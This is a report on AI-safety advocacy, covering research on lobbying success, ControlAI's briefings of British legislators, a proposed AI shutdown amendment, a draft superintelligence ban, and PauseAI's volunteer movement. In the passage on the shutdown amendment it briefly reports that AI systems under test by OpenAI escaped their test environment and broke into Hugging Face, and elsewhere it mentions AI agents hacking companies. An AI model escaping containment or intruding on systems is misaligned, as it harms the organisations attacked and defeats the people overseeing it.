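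A well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page appeared to contradict Grossmann by finding that the positions of business groups predicted policy better than those of advocacy organizations and unions. Grossmann replied that the study included only five public interest groups, mostly conservative, and no environmental, consumer or civil rights groups. The groups in Gilens and Page's data also got their way more often when they opposed a change (74% of the time) than when they wanted one (only slightly more than half the time).

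### What happens when researchers include the failures?

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, addressed survivorship bias by choosing their cases before anyone knew the outcomes. They drew organizations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, in proportion to how active they were, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to how much Medicaid paid social workers who visited nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

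Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. After four years, it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13. On 62 issues, lobbying started before the first two years of the study and continued after them. This supports the idea that a campaign needs somebody who will still be working on it years later, though so do the people defending the existing policy.

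Money made little difference. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won 47%. Citizen groups spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for corporations, but when they joined with unions or professional associations against business alone, they won seven of sixteen contests. Unions did worse, losing nine of the eleven issues on which they opposed business.

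Baumgartner and his colleagues offer several reasons. Rich organizations often had poorer allies on their side, and a large campaign tended to provoke another one against it, as Nader's campaign for a consumer agency did. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. That side got some change in five of the twelve cases where it wanted change, and prevented change in six of the seven where it wanted none. Earlier lobbying may also have shaped the existing policy, so a wealthy industry that seems to win nothing new may already have most of what it wants.

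The president's position mattered more than money. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration was pushing for change, but on only one of the eighteen where it was defending existing policy. Presidents probably prefer to back proposals that already have a good chance, so this comparison is confounded too, and Carter's support did not save the consumer agency. But the pattern fits the DDT case reasonably well, since the Environmental Defense Fund got its order after a more sympathetic agency took over pesticide regulation.

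This is some of the best evidence available on whether campaigns succeed, but it doesn't show whether founding an organization helps, because every issue in the sample already had at least one organization lobbying on it. Lobbying might explain little about which of these issues succeeded and still matter a great deal for an issue that has no organization. The sample also starts with lobbyists, so it probably includes too few lawsuits and minor regulations, where the Environmental Defense Fund and Nader's lawyers did much of their work.

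### How often do studies find an effect?

In 2002, Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed the evidence from 53 journal articles. Grossmann wrote that the articles often found a substantial effect of interest groups on policy, but Johnson and his colleagues cited the same review for "decidedly mixed" results on social movement organizations. Johnson and his colleagues also reported the review's conclusion that groups' apparent influence did not shrink when researchers controlled for public opinion. This is modest evidence against the worry that groups only seem influential because their causes are already popular, although polls are a crude measure of how alarmed people are.

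Newer reviews are less favourable. *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (Burstein 2019) examined tests, published in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018, of 19 theories of how advocacy affects policy. The theories' predictions matched the data just over half the time. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) covers articles in 68 journals from 2000 to 2020 that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy. It concludes that most often neither influenced policy.

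These tallies also need careful interpretation. An article that finds no statistically clear effect may have too few cases to detect one, as could happen with 30 yearly observations. But researchers tend to study causes that attracted attention, and journals may prefer articles that report an effect, so the published record could overstate advocacy's influence. The 2024 review also found that researchers showed almost no interest in whether their results applied beyond the cases they covered.

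These researchers can also miss some of a group's influence. In a review of research on advocacy organizations, Andrews and Edwards (2004) distinguished influence on institutions' long-term priorities from winning a policy or monitoring how officials carry it out. The environmental studies count hearings and statutes, so they would not count the 1972 order against DDT as a success, or a lawsuit that stopped an agency from weakening a rule.

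## How does ControlAI turn briefings into support for a ban on superintelligence?

ControlAI writes to politicians it has never met, briefs those who reply on the danger of superintelligence, and asks them to sign a public statement. By May 5, 2026, 125 British legislators had signed. But the statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and does not mention a ban. Only about a dozen MPs have also put their names to legislation, and Parliament has not passed any of it.

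### Origins, staff and money

Andrea Miotti founded the non-profit ControlAI and is its chief executive. It was active by 2023 and began its campaign among British legislators in December 2024, before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's risk book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. The book may have helped later, since ControlAI's supporters sent most of their early emails to legislators in the second half of 2025. But ControlAI also made 14 videos with popular online creators at around that time, and nobody has separated the two effects.

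The Union of Concerned Scientists drew on Ralph Nader's fame, and ControlAI also has a famous author's support. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the bestselling historian Yuval Noah Harari has personally endorsed the campaign.

ControlAI had a team of fewer than 15 people in March 2026, according to Andrea Miotti's (2026) summary of its results. About three of them work on British legislators, according to a May 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Miotti appeals to donors in the summary but does not name the existing ones. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, but they are not dues-paying members, so the group probably depends on patrons even more than the citizen groups in Walker's survey did.

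### From a cold email to a signature

Miotti argues that countries will not accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence until their leaders understand the danger, and that almost nobody was explaining it to legislators directly when ControlAI started. The group's Direct Institutional Plan is therefore to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. The eventual aim is a coalition of countries that bans superintelligence at home and pushes others to follow, with inspections and sanctions like those used against the spread of nuclear weapons.

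ControlAI's staff email legislators without being introduced first. If a legislator agrees to meet, the staff explain the risk of extinction in plain terms, then ask for a signature. Many politicians had never heard of the problem before the meeting. The staff later ask signatories to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament, such as by calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They do not have to say that they believe it themselves. In the second, they welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last, they ask the UK to deliver on Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for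 the most powerful AI.

Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterward. This rate is high, but politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation.

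Many people also seem to have signed without a briefing. If about half of the 160 meetings produced a signature, briefings account for roughly 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so people must have signed by email or before their meeting began, perhaps because they already agreed or a colleague had recommended signing.

The campaign has probably slowed. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that ControlAI's campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, a year after it started. The campaign added about 25 in the next five months, and in late July its supporters still put the total at "more than 125". The most receptive politicians may have signed first, but ControlAI's staff were also busy with legislation by then.

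### Do constituents' emails work as well?

ControlAI also gives the public online tools for writing to their representatives. About a quarter of its mailing list is British, and these subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails directly produced 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two briefings.

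The gap is much smaller if one counts hours of work. Three people working for sixteen months put in about 1,000 working days, or roughly 12 days for each of the 80 or so politicians who signed after a briefing. If an email takes three minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 50 to 100 hours, or 7 to 13 working days. This calculation is rough, because it counts the staff's work on debates and amendments as time spent on briefings and leaves out the work of building the mailing list. But it suggests that emailing wasn't a waste of time, especially since volunteers did it.

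The estimate for emails could also be too low, because an MP who has heard from constituents may be more willing to accept a meeting. But about half of the Westminster signatories are members of the Lords, who are unelected and have no constituents to email them, so ControlAI almost certainly had to recruit them directly.

### How does it compare with other British campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any similar one. They are not neutral. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, much of the data came from ControlAI, and the group had a chance to comment on their draft before publication. They also concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. They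 disclosed these ties and asked readers for criticism.

| Campaign and start | Who signed up | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 legislators, to a statement on AI | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers, to a climate and nature bill | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs, to a referendum on EU membership | About 12 months | 3–5 |
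| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | 80 now and over 130 at its peak, to broad principles | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50, to letters against climate policies | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors, to a pledge | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters, to a pledge | About 12 months | Unknown |
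| Results UK, 1986 | Over 375, as members of all-party groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs, to a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

They consider Zero Hour the closest match. It gained about 45 legislators a year, while ControlAI gained about 94. But about 63% of ControlAI's signatories were peers or members of the devolved legislatures, compared with 22% of Zero Hour's. Counting only MPs, both gained about 35 a year, with ControlAI signing up roughly 46 in sixteen months. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in one year. So ControlAI has been fast, but its lead over Zero Hour comes largely from signatories outside the Commons.

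The paper also rates ControlAI's request as demanding, in the same class as Zero Hour's. Its example of a demanding request is asking a politician to publicly back specific legislation, which could damage their career. Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill, but ControlAI's statement does not name one, so a middle rating would have been fairer.

However, ControlAI's cause was much less familiar. When it began, Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. It was probably harder to get 46 MPs to sign something about superintelligence than about the climate.

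After gathering signatures, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge both contributed to major national decisions. For the Big Ask, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organizations joined a coalition. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign's launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008. When the People's Pledge began, polls already showed 61% support for a referendum on the EU, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for one in October 2011. By June 2026, eighteen months into its own campaign, ControlAI had neither a government bill nor a comparable public movement.

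### Who else is talking to ministers?

AI companies have had far more access to ministers than ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of them, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organizations combined.

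Companies did not necessarily use all 530 meetings to argue against a ban, because ministers also meet them about investment, data centres and software for public services. The authors also acknowledge that they are comparing different things, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose.

The imbalance still matters, because British governments usually have a majority and control most of the Commons timetable. A hundred legislators outside the government can get a subject debated, but they can rarely pass a law that ministers oppose. Serving ministers cannot publicly sign a statement that departs from government policy, so ControlAI has signed up former ministers instead, such as Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI, and Lord Browne, who was defence secretary.

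### Debates without votes

ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. These appear to be the two January 2026 debates archived by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. On January 8 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. On January 29 the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether ministers planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence and, according to Parallel Parliament, thanked ControlAI for its support. Both debates were of a type that ends without a vote.

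The government was willing to talk about superintelligence but not to make commitments. On January 26, a minister declined to speculate about legislation in future sessions (Parallel Parliament). A week later Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government's research body on AI risk (Parallel Parliament).

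Johnson and his colleagues similarly found that American environmental organizations were linked more clearly to hearings than to laws.

### The shutdown amendment

ControlAI's first attempt to change a law was an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled it in March 2026 with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it.

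New clause 12 (NC12) would have let the government give itself "last-resort" powers to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text. A minister could use the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer network, and that this was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption, seriously weaken national security or severely harm human life. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and companies could challenge some of the enforcement measures in the High Court. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies.

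ControlAI wrote in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause defined superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. This slightly overstates what the clause does. The term appears in a list of dangers that the government would have to report on every six months. One of them is AI that can undermine national security on its own, escape human oversight and destabilise international relations, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". No power in the clause depends on whether a system meets that description.

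The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026, along with many other amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three of the others and rejected them all. They did not vote on NC12, and the bill passed that day without it.

In July Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the idea. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers there, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if it were still available elsewhere or if someone abroad built another (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting a BBC report).

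That is a strong objection to using the power against superintelligence in general, but a weaker one in the narrower emergency NC12 describes, where a system running in a British data centre is damaging British networks and switching it off might at least limit the harm. Sobel accepted that the switch had limits and presented it as a supplement to a ban.

The government then tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the October 19 amendment is meant to help ministers learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* describes a government clause that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

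This could become the most important legal change that ControlAI has helped to bring about, but its share of the credit is uncertain. The group had argued for more than a year that advanced AI was a security problem. But in July OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which would have worried ministers in any case. Another amendment in the June debate, about sending details of AI incidents to the AI Security Institute, was also closer to the government's stated purpose than NC12 was. The bill is not yet law. The Lords are due to consider it again on December 7, 2026, according to UK Parliament's timetable, after the Commons dealt with the Lords' changes in November.

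### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the finished text of 42 clauses, an example of how an organization can supply a bill that a single MP would struggle to write.

ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat, evade or override the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how well a system thinks, so an unstoppable hacking system might count, while a system that was brilliant only at mathematics presumably would not.

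The draft would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed.

A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, so much of the draft deals with what ControlAI calls precursors:

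- Computing power. Large suppliers of AI chips and computing capacity would have to record who used it and for what.
- Dangerous skills. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to stop their systems getting materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without meaningful human direction.
- Automated AI research. Deliberately building AI that does a substantial part of AI research by itself would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence.

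These rules would restrict work that companies are already doing. The hacking skill in the draft resembles what OpenAI's systems showed in July. If the bill had a real chance of passing, the companies' lobbyists would presumably point this out to any MPs who thought it covered only a distant technology.

Under the draft, ministers could send inspectors, suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence, and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time. They would also have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide and hold a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year. The treaty duty is intended to address the objection that other countries would carry on, since the offences would not cover work done wholly abroad. The domestic ban would still affect at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but a company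 could move its work abroad.

In December 2025, Sobel had called in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) for a law against pursuing superintelligence. He brought the bill on September 8, 2026, as a ten-minute rule motion (UK Parliament, 2026), in which an MP makes a short speech asking permission to introduce a bill. The slot comes at a busy time of day, which helps with publicity, but a bill introduced this way is not guaranteed time for a full debate.

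It is a private member's bill, and its prospects are poor. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to raise awareness. On the day of the speech, the government told reporters that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By early December the bill appeared to have got no further than its introduction.

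In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel conceded that the bill might not bring about a treaty by itself, but thought it would make the government face the threat. He wants AI regulation on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met about 100 legislators in nine months, and the group says its work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of that institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the book's ideas reached the Canadian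 Parliament partly through ControlAI's meetings.

ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. Between January and March 2026, the number of legislators it had briefed in Germany and Canada together rose from about 50 to more than 100. This was still the first stage of the process, and briefings are weak evidence of what German politicians will do.

In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee. By January 2026, its supporters had sent 160,000 messages to American and British legislators, most of which must have gone to Americans because the British total was much smaller. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence,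 create Dept. of AI* (2026)), but ControlAI's part in it is unclear.

### Does a signature cost a politician anything?

The 125 signatures are arguably weak evidence of support, because politicians risked little by signing. A Labour MP who signs is mostly asking the government to keep a Labour promise. Peers are unelected and have no voters to lose. Few voters had heard of superintelligence in 2025, so hardly any would punish a politician for opposing it. Congress supported Nader's consumer agency more readily when a presidential veto was certain, and British legislators may likewise be more willing to support a proposal that ministers will block.

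Signing the statement also doesn't commit a politician to a ban. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would be serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". A politician could support all of that and still vote against Sobel's bill. About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May, but only 11 MPs co-sponsored NC12, which was much milder than a ban.

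Politicians worry about looking foolish, and in early 2025 almost no legislator anywhere had publicly said that AI might threaten human survival. The first signatories took some risk, and each new one reduced it for the next. Miotti describes this as part of the plan, since people find it easier to talk about extinction when they know that others are worried about it.

The 125 signatures have probably been most useful for finding a few politicians willing to do more. Sobel signed a statement and later brought an amendment and a bill. ControlAI could not have known in advance which of several hundred politicians would go further, so it made sense to make a small request of them all. By that measure, three people did well in sixteen months.

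The support of ControlAI's MPs has not yet been tested by a vote that required them to oppose their own party, or by any other choice that put something they value at risk. The Senate's population resolution died in committee once members worried about Catholic voters. PauseAI argues that the MPs will not side with ControlAI in such a choice unless enough of their voters care, so it has focused on recruiting members.

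## How does PauseAI build a membership, and what has it achieved?

PauseAI recruits volunteers, mostly online, and trains them to run local groups that protest, write to politicians and recruit others. It began with one person in 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries by June 2026. Three months later, tens of thousands of people signed up to its British branch within days. Its campaigns have won meetings, signatures and press coverage, but it cannot plausibly claim credit for any law or regulation.

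### The open letter and three similar groups

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading laboratory paused. That May, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the letter inspired the group's name and that the institute was its largest single funder by April 2026.

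PauseAI wants a treaty to stop companies everywhere from developing the most advanced general-purpose AI until somebody can show that it is safe. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who took over as chief executive around the end of 2025, sees the demand for a pause partly as a way to organize people. Fournes argues that a movement needs one simple demand, and that the voters it attracts would also help pass other rules, such as limits on particular dangerous uses.

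PauseAI US shares PauseAI's aim but is a separate organization. Its director, Holly Elmore, is an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare. PauseAI's website still lists her among the heads of its national chapters, but PauseAI's leaders describe her group as distinct, with its own approach. PauseAI US set out to run both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4) fund. It had three employees in mid-2026, one of whom said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Nader's coalition never systematically organized such meetings for the consumer agency. In April 2026 PauseAI US organized a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

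The two organizations' shared name has caused trouble. Elmore publicly tells AI company employees that their jobs are immoral, and she has attacked other safety campaigners for associating with them. One of her targets wrote, in a discussion of PauseAI's fundraising, that this made it hard for others to work with her group, and that he would not give money to either organization while they had the same name. Another reader thought the field probably benefits from having someone so confrontational.

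Stop AI is the most radical of the three. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, started it in 2024 because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI rejects this, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Reichstadter later held a hunger strike outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and five people now lead it.

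### Volunteers who train volunteers

PauseAI grew from a server on the chat service Discord, where members held weekly calls. Individual volunteers began handing out flyers and contacting politicians in their own countries, and some of these efforts became national chapters. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, recalls that two people, including him, attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

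The German chapter has a routine for starting local groups. When a likely leader appears in a city, a full-time volunteer travels there to help with flyers and the first event. The new group joins a monthly call with the other groups. The chapter supplies meeting topics if the group wants them, and tries to make sure the group would survive if its leader moved away. Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead the chapter, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Few supporters will give up that much, so the chapter has to make smaller commitments easy.

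PauseAI's leaders prefer recruiting through friends to advertising. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organized before. If the same is true of AI activism, a book that convinces readers will rarely be enough to make them activists.

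Books still give PauseAI chances to recruit. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, the group held events in several countries, and its British branch and ControlAI planned an unofficial launch party in London. PauseAI thought the book might be the biggest moment for awareness since the 2023 letter.

National chapters choose most of their own activities but must follow a common charter, mission and code of conduct, and PauseAI can withdraw their right to use its name. Zero Population Growth's national office, by contrast, had no power over its chapters. PauseAI's leaders want control over chapters because they fear that newcomers will change the message. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI has partly encouraged this with a 2026 campaign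 that used the threat to jobs to start conversations about extinction.

It is hard to say how many members PauseAI has, because it counts several kinds of supporter.

| Kind of supporter | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of the main Discord server (undated) | More than 2,000 |
| Active volunteers (undated) | More than 100 |
| People applying to volunteer, mid-2026 | About 200 a month |
| Dues-paying members in France, mid-2026 | More than 100 |
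| People who signed up to PauseAI UK, September 2026 | Tens of thousands |

France has the only chapter that PauseAI calls self-sustaining. Until early 2026, PauseAI could not count how many people took part in a campaign. It then began using a tool that lets supporters send a personalized email to a politician in under a minute. In its first international campaign, before an AI summit in India, supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails.

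### Do persuaded politicians need voters behind them?

In a fundraising appeal in June 2026, PauseAI argued that experts have made a good case for controlling AI, but politicians who accept it do nothing because no voters are pressing them. It said that to act, these politicians would have to fight an industry that their governments are courting, and would risk looking foolish. Its main example was Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, who agreed with the group at its conference there in February 2026 but said she needed more public support.

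One politician's remark is weak evidence, especially since asking for public support can be a polite way of declining. But volunteers report similar conversations. At one Australian volunteer's first meeting, a politician's assistant said that no constituent had ever raised AI, although about four-fifths of Australians in surveys were worried about its harms. The volunteer concluded that worried people don't necessarily contact anyone.

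The most obvious evidence against the theory is that about half of the undecided politicians ControlAI briefs go on to sign its statement. But signing requires little sacrifice, and PauseAI is mainly talking about decisions that would require a politician to give something up.

The appeal's readers raised a harder case, the US administration's 2026 restriction of Fable, one of Anthropic's models, which no visible public campaign had asked for. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say that politicians never act without a constituency. He now claims only that they will not agree to a lasting international pause that constrains both a rich industry and their own ambitions. He added that if one president imposes a measure overnight, the next could undo it just as quickly.

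This version is more plausible but almost impossible to test, because no government has agreed to such a pause. PauseAI notes that governments adopted an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but argues that companies and governments have much more to gain from AI than from cloning. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the theory relies more on an argument about incentives than on any precedent.

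American voters may be starting to supply what PauseAI says is missing. In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre next door may not care about superintelligence. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) still thought that month that large majorities in several countries wanted more caution but did not yet treat the issue as extremely important.

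PauseAI can claim little credit for the American result. Political committees that favour AI safety or oppose the AI industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million on the elections, more than 70 times what PauseAI spent worldwide in its first three years.

### Money and the surge of September 2026

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and June 2026, or about $200,000 a year. PauseAI US planned to spend $260,000 on salaries alone in 2025. Many of PauseAI's organizers are unpaid. PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month through 2026, and at one point had collected about half of that from 46 donations.

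These small gifts could not support a paid staff. In the June appeal, PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The British branch cost about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI's central office could pay for it only until the end of June, according to Miller. Fournes then announced a large donation that would keep the organization going for about two more months, until December. If the money ran out, he planned to go back to relying on volunteers.

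In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how this drew attention to alarm within the industry. News stories also described AI agents hacking companies. PauseAI had been waiting for this kind of event. Its strategists had predicted that a sudden event would bring in crowds of new supporters, and that only a movement already in place could make use of them. Fournes urged everyone working on AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians.

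Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK, and protesters gathered outside Downing Street on September 15. On November 21 the group marched in London. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* puts the turnout in the hundreds, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts it at about 1,000. The higher figure is only about three times the February turnout. If 20,000 people signed up in September and all 1,000 marchers were among them, one in twenty came.

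Other groups organized people who were newly worried about AI. On October 20 an American group called Irreplaceable staged a national walkout to "freeze AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Public Citizen, which Nader founded, as a partner, but not PauseAI. In December the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped lead a march of hundreds of people through London against AI and the expansion of data centres.

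It is unclear whether the September surge has solved PauseAI's money problem. PauseAI was still organizing in late November, but on November 25 Gates (2026), who used to run a grassroots group, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates argued that extra money would be useful within weeks.

### What has changed in policy?

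PauseAI's best claim to have changed anything involves Google rather than a government. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Its British branch then wrote an open letter to the company's head, Demis Hassabis, which 60 politicians signed. TIME's article about the letter reported that Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could have planned the change already, and no law requires it to do the same next time.

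The government-facing results are all earlier steps in follow-through:

- At the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development beyond certain capabilities. PauseAI reports no further progress on this.
- PauseAI Germany briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its call for the government to support firm limits on AI.
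- PauseAI US supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It also looked for funders to put a stricter version on the 2026 ballot, but there is no sign that voters got to decide on one.

The June appeal was meant to persuade donors, so PauseAI would surely have mentioned a law or regulation if it could claim credit for one. The British government sounded sympathetic in September. On the day of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that ministers needed to "heed the warnings". But she meant the warnings of people developing the technology, so Coxon probably influenced her more than the protesters did.

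PauseAI's influence is also difficult to see because it leaves most of the drafting and briefing to groups like ControlAI and tries to make their proposals safer for politicians to support. Any success will therefore look like those groups' own. Apparently nobody has checked whether MPs who hear from an active local group are more likely to support a bill like Sobel's.

### Could a mass movement backfire?

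Some people who want to stop superintelligence development doubt that involving the public will help. In the discussion of PauseAI's appeal, one commenter passed on the argument that companies or politicians could take over a large, loosely informed movement and use it to pass rules that entrench the leading companies. Critics of regulation often make a similar argument about the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways.

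PauseAI's leaders accept the danger of capture and say that a single precise demand makes the movement harder to capture. Another commenter replied that an industry can capture regulators no matter how the regulation came about, so the objection also applies to quiet lobbying. That seems mostly right, though a small group of negotiators may be better than a crowd at noticing a bad clause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) also thinks that colleagues exaggerate the risk of involving the public. She considers too little regulation far more dangerous than too much.

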